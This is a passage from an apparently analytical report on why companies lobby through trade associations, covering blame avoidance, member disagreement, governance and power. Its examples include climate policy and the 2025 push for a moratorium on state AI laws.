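Federal lobbying reports don't record which side a company took on an issue, so they can't show whether developers leave lobbying on preemption to their trade associations. A company may also lobby for the same measure both on its own and through associations, as Meta and Microsoft did when they backed Senator Cruz's framework alongside five associations.

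Bombardini and Trebbi's model also leaves out the public's reaction to lobbying. Customers in the model care about prices and don't consider who lobbied for a tariff. An AI developer that has made public promises about safety can't count on its customers to ignore its lobbying.

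## Avoiding blame: reputation and deniability

A company can lose customers, employees or investors over an unpopular lobbying position, but only if they connect the position with the company. A TechNet letter posted online is public, but few outsiders can tell which members wanted it, so it is hard to connect with any one company.

Low attributability differs from deniability, which is a member's ability to disown a position when asked about it. A company can say, often truthfully, that it belongs to many associations and doesn't agree with all of them on everything. Secrecy differs from both because outsiders don't know that the lobbying happened at all. A company relies on secrecy when it gives money to a political group that doesn't name its donors.

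A company can keep its position hidden and still find it hard to deny its involvement. Google has an executive on TechNet's council, so it would find a TechNet letter harder to disown than a small member would, even though the letter doesn't reveal what Google wanted. A private meeting with a legislator is secret, but if someone leaks the notes, the company can't easily deny what it asked for. An association's public letter carries no risk of a leak.

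How easily a position can be attributed to a company also depends on the audience. A company's lobbyist can tell a legislator in private that the company supports its trade association's letter. The legislator then knows more about the company's position than its customers do, which may suit the company.

### The "collective irresponsibility" argument

In 2020 the European Union began debating Euro 7, a set of stricter limits on car exhaust. Volkswagen opposed the limits through two associations of car manufacturers, one European and one German, and made no public statement of its own. Bosch, Germany's largest maker of car parts, also complained about the cost, but answered the EU's public consultations in its own name and arranged its own meetings with policymakers.

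In *Collective irresponsibility*, Toenshoff (2025) argues that the usual explanations can't account for this difference. Volkswagen employed more than twice as many lobbyists in Brussels as Bosch, so it had the staff to lobby alone. Neither carmakers nor parts makers disagreed much among themselves about the rules, so disagreement doesn't explain the difference either. But Volkswagen sells cars to the public, is publicly traded and had already had an emissions scandal. Bosch belongs to a foundation and the Bosch family, and its car-parts business sells mainly to other companies.

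Toenshoff assumes that customers punish companies for unpopular lobbying and reward them for popular lobbying. Customers may dislike an unpopular position itself, or take it as a sign that the company is far from meeting a new standard. Toenshoff also assumes that customers can't tell who pushed for an association's position, because they don't see what happens inside the association and know that associations don't always reflect every member's view.

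Customers might still blame every member equally, so the argument also depends on the premise that leaving a whole sector is harder for a customer than switching firms. A driver who is angry with Volkswagen can buy a Renault, but one who is angry with all carmakers has to give up driving. If every carmaker's reputation falls by the same amount, none of them loses customers to the others.

A company should therefore take popular positions alone, to get the credit, and leave unpopular ones to its association. Volkswagen took a popular position alone a year later, when the EU consulted on phasing out combustion engines. It had ambitious plans for electric cars and lobbied in its own name for strict targets. Associations have little to fear from the public because their income comes from members, some of whom want an association that will say unpopular things.

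Toenshoff suggests that this protection may be enough to justify a large company's dues, which would help to solve Olson's puzzle of why firms pay for a collective good. But a company that free-rides on others' lobbying risks even less blame. Avoiding blame therefore explains why a company that has decided to lobby would do so through an association, but not why it lobbies at all.

Volkswagen and Bosch also differ less than they appear to, because Bosch sells power tools and household appliances under its own name and could lose retail customers too. The two companies can illustrate the argument, but a test would need a much larger sample.

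### What companies say when their associations lobby

Toenshoff used scores from InfluenceMap, a non-profit that rates the climate lobbying of more than 450 large companies and of the associations they belong to. Scores range from 0, for lobbying entirely at odds with the Paris Agreement, to 100, for lobbying fully in line with it. Each company gets one score for its own lobbying and another for its associations', with more weight on associations it has closer ties to. The supporting information to *Collective Irresponsibility* lists Apple at 86 for its own lobbying and 64 for its associations', and Foxconn, which makes electronics for other brands, at 64 and 67.

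About 38% of the companies counted as consumer-facing, meaning that they earned at least a quarter of their revenue from products sold to the public, sold those products under a name buyers could recognize, and did not have a near-monopoly. The gap between a company's own score and its associations' score was about 7 points wider for these companies than for the others. That is a sizeable difference, since the scores have a standard deviation of around 13. The difference shrank to about 5 points when Toenshoff compared companies within the same sector.

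Toenshoff then looked at individual topics, such as carbon taxes, to see where the gap came from. In 72% of cases for consumer-facing companies and 63% for the others, a company and its associations both took a position and the company's was greener. At other times the company said nothing while an association lobbied. Silence depended heavily on InfluenceMap's rating of positions on each topic, which runs from −2 (clear opposition to climate policy) to 2 (clear support).

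| Associations' average position | Consumer-facing companies silent | Other companies silent |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly to climate policy (−1.5) | 33.5% | 26% |
| Friendly to climate policy (1.5) | 4% | 10.5% |

The fall from 33.5% to 4% fits the argument. But silence also fell by more than 15 points among companies with few or no retail customers to offend, so other pressures, likely from employees and investors, must account for perhaps half of the fall. Even when associations were at their least friendly, about two-thirds of consumer-facing companies had taken their own position on the same topic.

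InfluenceMap favours stronger climate policy, and its staff decide what counts as unfriendly. If they were equally harsh on everyone, companies' and associations' scores would both be too low, but the gap between them would be unaffected. A bigger problem is that the scores draw on company websites and interviews with chief executives as well as submissions to governments. A company that sells to the public has more reason to publish green statements, which could raise its score even if it never used an association to avoid blame. A food company's association may also score low because its members include oil and steel companies. Comparing companies within a sector reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

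### The airline experiment

Toenshoff surveyed 3,638 people in Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands to check whether customers react as the argument assumes. They all read that the EU was considering a tax on jet fuel and tighter limits on airlines' emissions. Most then read about lobbying on these measures by one or more of three organizations: an airline that opposed them, an airline that supported them, and the European airlines' association, which opposed them. The text identified the airlines only as Airline A and Airline B.

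Respondents then imagined booking a holiday. They chose between flights on the two airlines, sometimes at the same price and sometimes with the greener airline costing €4, €8 or €30 more. They also chose between each airline and a train, which took longer and involved a change.

| Lobbying that respondents read about | Change in share choosing the greener airline |
|---|---|
| One airline against | +28 points |
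| One airline for | +28 points |
| One airline against, the other for | +38 points |
| Association against | +2 points (not significant) |
| Association and one airline against | +21 points |
| Association against, one airline for | +30 points |
| Association and one airline against, the other for | +36 points |

Reading only about the association's lobbying made almost no difference to which airline people chose, but the design nearly guaranteed this, because nothing they read set one airline apart from the other. The choice between plane and train is a better test, since it let them punish the whole industry. They did blame the airlines, rating both flights about half a point less attractive on a scale from 0 to 10. But they weren't significantly more likely to take the train or to say they would fly less in future.

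Italy was a partial exception. Italians who read about the association were about 9 points less likely to choose a flight over the train, but they were also less willing to cut down on flying, which makes little sense as a reaction to the same news. With so many comparisons, one or both results could be due to chance. The combined estimates for all four countries are too imprecise to rule out a modest shift towards the train.

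When the association opposed the measures and one airline openly supported them, the silent airline lost most of the association's protection. It did only 6 to 8 points better than if it had opposed the measures itself. An association therefore protects its members best when they agree, or at least when none of them sees an advantage in publicly disagreeing.

The choices were hypothetical, and some of the answers are hard to believe. When the greener airline cost €30 more, 6.5% of people who had read nothing about lobbying chose it, compared with about 30% of those who had read that the cheaper airline opposed the measures. Few travellers would pay €30 more because of an airline's position on a fuel tax, and people answering questions about climate policy may pick whatever sounds responsible. Toenshoff also expects real reactions to be smaller.

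Most customers probably never hear about lobbying, although newspapers do report it. Toenshoff searched ten British and Irish newspapers from 1989 to 2020 and found reports of climate lobbying by 710 companies and 148 associations. BP had the most mentions among the companies, with 371, and the Confederation of British Industry had the most among the associations, with 246. These counts don't show how many customers read the reports or remembered them when they bought petrol.

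Companies may take precautions anyway. One association representative told Toenshoff that member companies were "terrified" of how consumers and investors would react to their lobbying. Political donations also provide evidence of such caution. *The Price of Political Ties* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2026) examines donations by corporate political action committees, which must be made public. After fatal school shootings, donations to Republican candidates for the House in competitive districts fell by 70% and returned to normal within nine months. The drop was larger among companies with more exposure to consumers. This finding doesn't involve associations, but it shows companies pulling back from a visible political tie when it becomes embarrassing, then resuming it once attention fades.

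### When secret political activity comes to light

Leaks offer another way to measure how much blame hurts a company. If investors expect a political tie to do harm, the company's share price should fall when the tie becomes public. Werner (2017), in *Investor Reaction to Covert Corporate Political Activity*, studied the accidental release of a list of companies that had given to a Republican non-profit. He compared each company's share price with the price predicted from movements in the wider market. On average, the exposed companies did better than predicted, especially in heavily regulated industries. Companies did worse if their shareholders had recently proposed a resolution asking them to disclose political spending.

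*Reexamining investor reaction to covert corporate political activity* (Minefee, McDonnell and Werner, 2021) applied the same method to a different leak and got the opposite result. In 2011 a whistleblower revealed the corporate sponsors of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts bills for state legislators to introduce. The sponsors' share prices fell on average, and fell further at companies with liberal-leaning employees. More than 59% of the 169 companies had negative returns, according to *Companies Take Risks When Making Secret Political Contributions*, a summary of both studies by the Texas McCombs business school. Average losses ranged from 0.06% to 2.66%, depending on the number of days counted.

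Werner attributes the difference to the two groups' reputations. The non-profit in the earlier study had links to the Republican Governors Association, and investors saw the donations as a way to get access to governors. ALEC was already under attack over its positions on gun laws and voter registration. Investors therefore seem to react to what was kept secret rather than to secrecy itself.

*Going Dark* (Guedhami, Knill and colleagues, 2025) followed companies for two years after these leaks and a third one, using the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. The ratio rose by 7.7% for donors to the Republican governors' group and by 2.8% for ALEC's sponsors, so the initial fall in ALEC sponsors' share prices doesn't seem to have lasted. It fell by 14.1% for donors to Americans for Job Security, which had paid for attack advertisements against President Obama. That drop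 seems very large for a leaked donation. The leak came in 2019, so the following two years include the pandemic, and comparing the donors with similar companies may not fully remove the pandemic's effects.

These studies concern secret donations, whereas trade associations are usually open about whom they represent. Werner thinks the public sees lobbying through an association as more legitimate than covert giving. Still, the results suggest that the reputational risk depends on the cause and on who is watching. A company with activist shareholders or politically engaged staff has more to lose from an unpopular position than its consumer sales alone would indicate.

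McDonnell and Werner found in *Into the Dark* that after activists called a boycott of a company, its political action committee gave less to candidates, while its chief executive personally gave more and the company spent more on lobbying. The company may be trying to escape notice. In *Corporate Political Power*, Shanor, McDonnell and Werner (2021) offer another reason why companies with bad reputations use channels that are harder to trace: politicians refuse or return their open donations.

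The same could be true of associations. A senator who would rather not be seen helping Meta may be glad to cite a letter from TechNet or the Chamber of Commerce instead. The association then protects the senator as well as the company, so the company might use it even if its customers paid no attention to politics.

*Theoretical Light in Empirical Darkness* (Jia, Markus and Werner, 2023) develops a general theory of when law-abiding companies hide their political activity. It distinguishes between working through other organizations, such as think tanks, and manipulating public information to obscure the company's role. According to Texas McCombs' summary, *What Makes Companies Choose Dark Money?*, a company in the paper's mathematical model is more likely to hide its activity when hiding takes few resources, when getting caught would do it little harm, and when a legislator's support is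 hard to win. It is also more likely to hide when it would receive most of the benefit or bear most of the cost of a policy.

Trade associations partly fit this theory. A company that already pays dues can get some cover at almost no extra cost, and exposure does little harm when the membership list is public. But associations tend to drop requests that benefit only one member, so a company with such a request would do better with a quiet meeting or a front group.

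### The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax bill that would have barred states and localities from regulating AI for ten years. The clause surprised people who follow the industry and outraged state governments, according to *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). Officials in all 50 states criticized the ban, as did dozens of advocacy groups. By Toenshoff's argument, a company would want its association to defend a measure like this.

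Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported in late June 2025 that companies had "largely deferred to trade associations" on the proposed ban on state AI rules. These associations included the US Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, which represents internet and telecommunications companies. INCOMPAS's chief executive, the former congressman Chip Pickering, lobbied for the ban on behalf of members including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, citing the Financial Times.

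The companies had plenty of their own lobbyists. Eight large technology companies, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's parent, spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Issue One's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes, Big Tech's lobbying*. Some of that lobbying may have supported the ban. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025) reported that Meta, Amazon and Google lobbied on AI in the second quarter, and that Anthropic lobbied on the AI provisions of the tax bill. The companies may have left the public argument to associations while making the same case privately.

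A few people did defend the ban openly. Fred Humphries, a Microsoft vice president, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, campaigned for the ban on social media. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the New York Times. Supporters offered to shorten the ban to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from the bill.

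This pattern is roughly what we would expect if companies were trying to avoid blame. Anduril sells to armed forces and Andreessen's firm invests in companies, so neither depends much on the public's goodwill. Microsoft has many retail customers but earns most of its money from businesses. Anthropic took the position more popular with the industry's critics, and did so in its own name. But these are only four cases, and Luckey and Andreessen speak openly on many subjects.

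This division of labour could also have other explanations. Preemption helps every AI company, so an association would naturally lobby for it even if no company feared blame. The clause also appeared with little warning, and an association can speak for dozens of companies faster than each can clear its own statement with lawyers. Senators may also have found a request from the Chamber of Commerce more persuasive than one from Meta.

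Companies may also have feared looking partisan. The ban was part of the president's main piece of legislation, a tax bill that every Democrat in Congress opposed, so defending the ban meant taking sides on the bill. Werner thinks the greatest reputational danger for a company today is being seen as Republican or Democratic. A company that was happy to defend preemption might still have wanted to stay out of the fight over the bill.

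Google and OpenAI had already asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, in public comments submitted under their own names in March 2025, so neither was likely trying to hide its general view. They could still have wanted to avoid defending a ten-year ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them, which is much harder to explain to the public than a single national standard.

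Internal emails would be the best evidence of motive, but companies' later behaviour could also help. A company that only wanted to share the work of lobbying should be willing to state its position when a reporter asks. If it declines to answer while its association lobbies, avoiding blame becomes a more likely explanation. That explanation would be more likely still if the company publicly supported preemption once Congress paired it with popular safety rules.

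The associations gave their members only limited cover in the press. By August, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) had named OpenAI, Meta and Google as companies pushing to block state regulation. It also quoted Kouri Marshall of Chamber of Progress, who said lawmakers should invite innovation rather than drive it out of their states. Each of the named companies can still disown that statement because it came from an association.

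## How disagreement among members produces weak or hostile positions

A company that says it disagrees with its trade association's position may be telling the truth, because members often disagree and their committee may settle on a position that most of them would not have chosen.

People often call such a position the "lowest common denominator", but they mean different things by it. *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* (Meager, 2024), an article in the Financial Times publication Sustainable Views, applies the phrase to fossil-fuel companies that push their associations into blocking climate policy. *Lobbying by Trade Associations on EU Climate Policy* (Fagan-Watson, Elliott and Watson, 2015) quotes a campaigner who used almost the same phrase for general statements with little detail.

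When members disagree about a bill, their association may say nothing, take a diluted position such as endorsing the bill's aims while asking for more flexibility, or oppose the bill outright because the members with the most to lose want that. Only the diluted position is a lowest common denominator, because it is weak or vague enough for every member to accept. If some members support the bill, outright opposition does not reflect their views.

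### A worked example

Suppose an association has five members, and legislators are considering a safety bill. On a scale of strictness from 0 to 100, current law is at 10 and the bill is at 50. Each member has a preferred level and favours whichever option is nearer to it.

| Member's preferred level | Distance from current law (10) | Distance from the bill (50) | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 30 | Current law |
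| 40 | 30 | 10 | The bill |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | The bill |
| 70 | 60 | 20 | The bill |
| 90 | 80 | 40 | The bill |

Four of the five members favour the bill, so under majority rule the association supports it. If the association requires unanimity, the fifth member, at 20, can block that support. This is a laggard veto, which lets the members least ready for a rule stop their association from supporting it. But the other four can also veto opposition, so the association says nothing.

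The members might also agree to "oppose unless amended". The member at 20 would accept a bill no stricter than 30, which is as far from its preferred level as current law is. The others all prefer 30 to current law, but three of them would much rather have the bill at 50. Those three have reason to ask for the amendment only if they expect the bill to fail without it. Otherwise, they do better by keeping the association quiet. A legislator counting letters for and against would probably count the association's letter as opposition, even though every member wants a stricter law than the current one.

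To explain outright opposition, we must also assume that the member at 20 cares most and the others don't resist. Suppose the association's position is the average of what its members want, weighted by how hard each one works for it. If they all work equally hard, the average is 56. If the member at 20 works five times as hard as each of the others, the average falls to 40. That is weaker than most members want but still closer to the bill than to current law, so the association would support the bill and ask for changes. The average falls below 30, where the association would prefer current law, only if the member at 20 works more than 14 times as hard as each of the others.

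The association can also end up opposing the bill more easily than this. If members just choose between supporting and opposing it, and their votes are weighted by effort, the member at 20 wins five to four. If the other members are busy and send no comments, its view is the only one staff receive. Because staff commonly take silence as consent, a position most members dislike can even look unanimous.

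### Near-unanimity and silence

The best-known account of divided associations is *American Business and Public Policy* (1963), by Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Anthony Dexter. Their study of lobbying over trade law described a norm of near-unanimity, under which an association stays out of a fight that splits its members. *Who Governs the Business Association?* (Egerod, Libgober and Thieme, 2026) argues that political scientists accepted this account too readily and neglected counter-examples, including some from the 1963 book.

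Fagan-Watson, Elliott and Watson, of the Policy Studies Institute in London, found some support for the norm in ten interviews with association staff, campaigners and others involved in EU climate policy. One association representative aimed to get as close to unanimity as possible, but said that its official position papers nearly always had a footnote naming an organization that disagreed, so a lone dissenter there could not veto a position. A campaigner also recalled an association that withdrew a letter after an internal argument, but someone had already leaked the letter to campaigners, so the association may have withdrawn it out of embarrassment rather than because of the norm.

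Associations may keep such norms because they make a letter more believable. *Group Talk* (Libgober and Li, 2024) models a group of firms that each have some information about whether a policy would work. If the firms want the policy much more than a policymaker does, the policymaker can't learn anything from their separate endorsements, since each firm has reason to endorse it whatever its information. An association with a known voting rule can be more persuasive because it can endorse the policy only if enough members vote for it. At its first meeting in 1913, for instance, the US Chamber of Commerce voted 715 to 9 for a permanent commission on tariffs. President Wilson and the Democrats in Congress were sceptical at first but eventually created one.

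In this model, policymakers have to know an association's decision rule, though the rule doesn't have to be unanimity. Few modern associations publish theirs, so a legislator has less reason to trust their letters than the model suggests.

An association may keep lobbying even when its members disagree. In 1962 President Kennedy asked Congress for more power to cut tariffs. The National Association of Manufacturers, whose members were divided, took no position. The Chamber's board endorsed most of the bill but needed its members' approval at the annual meeting, where protectionists opposed the motion. According to Egerod and colleagues, it failed twice before it passed on a third vote, after many delegates had left. If it had failed again, the Chamber would still have lobbied for the bill under a resolution for freer trade that it had adopted in 1960. An association with a standing policy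 against regulation could keep lobbying in the same way while its members argued about a particular bill.

### Diluted positions

In *Assessing Trade and Business Groups' Positions on Climate Change* (2013), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that favours stronger climate policy, rated ten of the 14 American associations most active on the subject as offering only limited support for climate action. Three had endorsed a specific policy. Two of these represented wind and solar companies, which had obvious reasons to agree. The third was the Edison Electric Institute, which represents a diverse membership of investor-owned electric utilities.

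The Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives of large American companies, has taken both hostile and weak positions on regulating emissions from power plants. In 2011 it urged the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to stop trying to regulate greenhouse gases from power plants and other stationary sources. When the EPA proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would have limited power plants' emissions, Business Roundtable (2014) raised four "areas of concern", including the cost to the economy and the reliability of electricity. In comments on a later rule, Business Roundtable (2023) shared the EPA's goal of cutting emissions but asked for more flexibility.

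The later comments may not have been compromises between members who disagreed, though they read that way. By 2023, every Roundtable power company that the rule would directly affect aimed to be carbon neutral by 2050 or earlier. These companies could all have wanted lower emissions but thought the rule too rigid. A weak position is therefore poor evidence of disagreement unless members' own views are also known.

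How an association consults its members can also bias the position it takes. In 2017 the Roundtable surveyed its members and drew up a list of "top regulations of concern" (Skibell, 2017, *CEOs want to slash Clean Power Plan, WOTUS, ozone curbs*). It then asked the Trump administration to rewrite the Clean Power Plan. Yet the year before, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon had backed the plan in court against a challenge by industry groups and more than half of the states (Carrier Management, 2016). A survey like the Roundtable's collects complaints, because a company that is happy with a regulation has little reason to mention it. In the worked example, only the member at 20 would have put the bill on the list.

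### Opposition that many members didn't ask for

Climate disclosure is the clearest case of an association opposing a rule that many of its leading members supported. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, finalized a rule requiring companies to report their climate risks. Three months later the Business Roundtable filed a brief supporting a lawsuit to strike it down. Hiar and Clark (2024), in *Business Roundtable targets climate rule supported by its members*, checked what the companies on the Roundtable's 27-member board had told the SEC. More than a fifth had supported the rule, including Apple, Citi and Cisco, whose chief executive chaired the Roundtable. Only four (Walmart, General Motors, Nasdaq and ConocoPhillips) had publicly opposed it, and the majority had done neither.

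The Roundtable's opposition also hardened as the rule got weaker. *Business Lobby Group Pushes Oil and Gas Industry Agenda on Climate* (Peterson 2024, Union of Concerned Scientists) notes that the Roundtable at first broadly supported climate disclosure while criticizing parts of the proposal. The SEC dropped many of those parts, including a requirement to report emissions from the use of a company's products. The Roundtable then argued that the SEC had no authority to issue the rule, an objection it had not raised in its earlier comments.

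A rule that moves towards the least willing members' position should attract less opposition, but those members' best strategy also depends on what they can get. They could hope to weaken the climate disclosure rule while the SEC was still drafting it, and to get rid of it once others had sued. Some members may also have wanted climate disclosure but objected to the SEC claiming broad powers. If so, the brief had more support than their comments suggest.

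Meager's interviews with three former sustainability officers at large technology companies in California may explain why the rule's supporters didn't stop the brief. One said that climate policy is "existential" for a few members, typically fossil-fuel companies, but only a "nice to have" for the rest. The officer added that technology companies' lobbyists put up with the Chamber's position on climate because it was closely aligned with them on cybersecurity, data privacy and tax. A technology company that fought hard over climate might use up goodwill it needed for a tax bill. By Peterson's count, oil and gas companies had also paid the Roundtable more than the rule's supporters on its board had, which may have made a fight harder to win.

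These officers had lost arguments inside their own companies, so they had reason to see the associations as captured. But people who watched a different association described something similar. A former aide to a member of the European Parliament told Fagan-Watson and colleagues that the most interested companies had "the biggest voice" in the working groups of BusinessEurope, a federation covering many industries. A campaigner said that energy-intensive companies supplied most of the experts in its climate policy group, and that some of those experts had been there for years. Few companies with a mild interest in climate policy would match this effort, which is the kind described in the worked example.

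Association staff rejected this account. One told the researchers that members had agreed to everything the association did and that every position began in meetings with members. If silence counted as agreement, this could be true even if most members had little to do with the result.

### Associations that moved

Associations that share many members can take different positions, which suggests that a few determined opponents cannot always control an association. At least 60 members of the Business Roundtable also belonged to the Chamber of Commerce in 2020, according to World Resources Institute's *Despite Shared Membership, US Chamber of Commerce and Business Roundtable at Odds* (2020). That year the Roundtable endorsed a price on carbon, while the Chamber did not. The Chamber's many other members, its leaders or its committees could account for the difference.

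The Roundtable's support also committed it to fairly little. It endorsed a principle rather than a particular bill, and it was unclear whether the group would lobby Congress for that principle. A member that would fight a specific carbon price might not block a general statement.

The members with the most at stake in a policy don't always push their association to oppose it. EURELECTRIC, the European electricity industry's association, asked the EU to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, while associations for steel, chemicals, paper and metals opposed reforms to the EU's carbon market. Many power companies could probably expect to gain from a high and stable carbon price, so those with the most at stake may have pushed EURELECTRIC towards a stricter policy.

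Even the least willing members may prefer a modest rule to none. In the worked example, all five members would oppose a bill to lower the law from 10 to 0. The Edison Electric Institute has behaved roughly like this. In May 2024 it challenged a new power-plant rule over its reliance on carbon capture, but asked the court's permission to defend other parts (Farah 2024, *EEI joins fight against EPA power plant rule*). At least one member said it might defend the rule itself, according to E&E News. When the EPA planned to stop regulating power plants' carbon emissions, the institute urged it to write a rule that would survive in court (Chemnick 2025, *Industry shows tension over EPA plan to kill climate rule*).

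The Chamber has also resisted deregulation. In 2019 it publicly split with the White House over a plan to freeze vehicle emissions and mileage standards, according to Axios' *Corporate heavyweights split with Trump on energy regulatory rollbacks* (2019).

### Do members privately agree?

All of this assumes that members who say they disagree with their association mean it. They may instead be glad that it opposes a rule they have publicly supported. Toenshoff describes this kind of blame avoidance, which to outsiders can look the same as losing an argument in committee.

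A company's claim to disagree with its trade association is weak evidence that it does. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Tricks of the Trade* (2014) reports that 15 companies on the board of the National Association of Manufacturers answered a 2013 questionnaire, and nine of them called their climate positions "mixed" or "inconsistent" compared with the association's. The questionnaire was sent on behalf of investors, and companies had reason to look green to them. Many companies, especially smaller ones, gave answers suggesting that they felt unable to change their associations' positions. They may have argued for a different position and lost, but saying so also deflects blame for the association's position.

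Specific requests to a regulator are better evidence of what a company wants, because the regulator might grant them. InfluenceMap's *Industry Groups and the SEC Climate Disclosure Rule* compares members' comments with their associations' opposition. Apple asked the SEC for a stricter rule than the final one, requiring companies to report emissions from their entire value chains and have a third party check the figures. Apple had reported its own emissions for a decade, so such a rule would probably have cost it less than many other companies. It had little apparent reason to secretly want the rule struck down, although it also told the SEC that the existing approach to annual reports was generally right.

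Private arguments would be more convincing evidence of a company's sincerity than public ones, since the company gains no public credit for them. According to Trellis, Microsoft and General Motors privately pressed the Roundtable to support the climate provisions of President Biden's Build Back Better bill. But the talks did reach the press, and General Motors later opposed the SEC's disclosure rule. A company can sincerely support one climate policy and still welcome its association's opposition to another.

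A company shows its position more clearly by publicly opposing its association during a policy fight than by noting the disagreement in a sustainability report. Salesforce, Microsoft and Google took public positions of this kind when they backed California's climate disclosure bill against the state's chamber of commerce. A company can also leave its association. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council over chips.

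The best evidence of whether members secretly agreed with an association's position or were defeated would be their comments on its drafts and records of what their own lobbyists told officials. Members who disagreed should have objected, and those who privately agreed should have approved the draft or made the same case themselves. Many members probably never replied, and neither explanation fits them because they didn't care enough to take part.

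A company may not have a single private view, either. Dominic Gogol of the We Mean Business Coalition, which promotes corporate climate action, told Meager that a board and its sustainability team can approve a climate target that the company's tax teams and lobbyists don't support or haven't even heard about. The sustainability team could then sincerely object to an association's letter that the company's lobbyist had approved.

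## How much the largest members control

A large company can influence its association by having more votes than other members, paying more of the budget, holding a seat on the board or threatening to leave. These don't always go together. A company with one vote among eighty can still get its way if the staff fear losing its dues, while a company with a board seat may find that the other directors disagree.

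Most research on how much the largest members control follows one association at a time. *Who Governs the Business Association?*, a June 2026 draft by Egerod and colleagues, covers 1,695 American associations. It uses their tax filings for 2010 to 2020, which name board members and executives but usually not the companies they work for, so the researchers looked up the names in a database of directors and senior managers at publicly traded companies. They also asked the Internal Revenue Service for the governing documents of a random sample of 328 associations and received 112 sets.

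### Votes

Most of these documents give small members as much formal power as large ones. In 46% of the associations, each member has one vote. In another 22%, some classes of member can't vote but the rest have equal votes, and in 9%, every member sits on the board and has one vote there. About 10% give more votes to members with more resources. In 6%, the board chooses its own successors, and members outside it have no vote.

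Voting rules that favor the largest members can still leave them short of a majority. The 1993 bylaws of the Reserve City Bankers association allowed four representatives to each of the 40 largest eligible institutions, three to each of the next 40 and two to each of the next 45. If all 125 had joined and sent everyone they could, the top 40 would have had 160 of 370 votes, or 43%. The US Chamber of Commerce's model bylaws for local chambers include a more unequal option, which gives a company up to ten votes depending on how much it invests.

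The percentages are rough, because the tax authorities had no documents for most of the sample, and the missing documents seem to depend on when an association was founded. Equal votes may matter less than they appear to, because members typically use them to elect a board, and the staff and committees then write the letters.

### Dues and the threat to leave

Members' dues are much less equal. Of the 1,013 associations with data on dues, 87% charge different members different amounts. The highest rate is typically about 3.8 times the lowest, although in one association it is more than 6,000 times. Egerod and colleagues estimate that the ratio of highest to lowest rate is about 74% higher in an association with ten times the budget of another.

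When the top dues rate is 3.8 times the bottom one, an association can depend quite heavily on a few members. If ten members pay the top rate and ninety pay the bottom one, the ten provide about 30% of the dues. But a single member seldom dominates. The highest rate is typically only a third above the second highest, and that gap doesn't widen as budgets grow. A rich association is therefore more likely to depend on a group of large companies than on any one of them.

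A company that pays a trade association a lot can threaten to leave. It may never have to say so openly, because the association's staff can work out what they would lose, and this makes the threat very hard to study. The threat is more believable from a company with its own lobbyists, which loses less by leaving. Small members also have some leverage, because an association without them can't easily claim to speak for its industry.

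The National Association of Manufacturers shows how a need for money can change who runs a trade association. In the 1950s several of its leaders were, or later became, members of the John Birch Society, a far-right anti-communist group. The association was losing 12% to 13% of its members a year, mostly because of mergers and cost-cutting. According to the historian Jennifer Delton, whose account Egerod and colleagues summarize, it needed larger manufacturers who could pay higher dues, and their executives allied with its more liberal managers. By 1964 executives from companies such as General Electric and US Steel had replaced the old conservatives on the executive committee, although most members were still smaller and more conservative firms. The association then ran seminars urging companies to comply with the Civil Rights Act and hire Black workers, as its large members moved it away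 from the views of the majority.

### Board seats

Companies represented on association boards have more than eight times the assets of other publicly traded companies in their industries, and are 25 percentage points more likely to lobby the federal government in a given year. These differences don't establish that associations favour their biggest members, because the comparison group includes companies that never joined. Associations often keep their membership lists secret, so Egerod and colleagues couldn't compare board members with ordinary members. If large companies are more likely to join, they would be overrepresented on boards even if associations chose board members at random.

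The figures also leave out most of the people on these boards. In the typical association, the researchers could link only 4% of the entries to a listed company. Many of the others work for private companies, other associations or state chapters, and some have names too common to match. Large companies may therefore dominate the boards less than the identified seats suggest.

Only 47% of associations ever kept at least half of a board in place for four years, and only 10% did for seven. But a company can keep its seat by sending someone new, so counting names can overstate how often companies leave. Ed Knight of the stock exchange company Nasdaq joined TechNet's executive council in 2018 and served nearly four terms. When he stepped down, his Nasdaq colleague John Zecca joined the council, according to TechNet.

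### When a lobbying company joins the board

To find out if board seats matter, Egerod and colleagues tested whether associations became more likely to lobby after a company that lobbies joined the board. Using a difference-in-differences design, they compared the change in lobbying among associations that gained such a company with the change among those that did not.

Suppose that associations without a lobbying company on the board became one percentage point more likely to lobby between 2014 and 2015. A group of associations that lobbied 20% of the time in 2014 should then have reached 21% in 2015 if their boards had not changed. If a lobbying company joined each of those boards and the group reached 24%, the estimated effect is three percentage points. The actual method does this for many years at once, using each association's usual behaviour and the general trend to predict what it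 would have done otherwise.

Associations became somewhat more likely to lobby, mainly when the new company was large for its industry and the association's board had low turnover. Where turnover was high, the arrival of a large company made no clear difference. The effects in the main analysis were at most a few percentage points. Unequal dues did not strengthen the effect in that analysis, though they did for large companies when the researchers used a looser method of matching associations to lobbying records.

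The researchers assume that both groups of associations would have followed the same trend if no lobbying company had joined their boards. They found no sign that the groups were already diverging, which supports this assumption. But a company might join a board because it knows the association is about to start lobbying, or the staff might recruit it for that purpose. Either would produce the same pattern even if the company didn't change anyone's mind.

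The measure of turnover is also crude. An association counts as having low turnover if the researchers could find at least one company that stayed on its board over four years. Since they could identify so few companies, they may have put some associations in the high-turnover group only because the companies that stayed were private.

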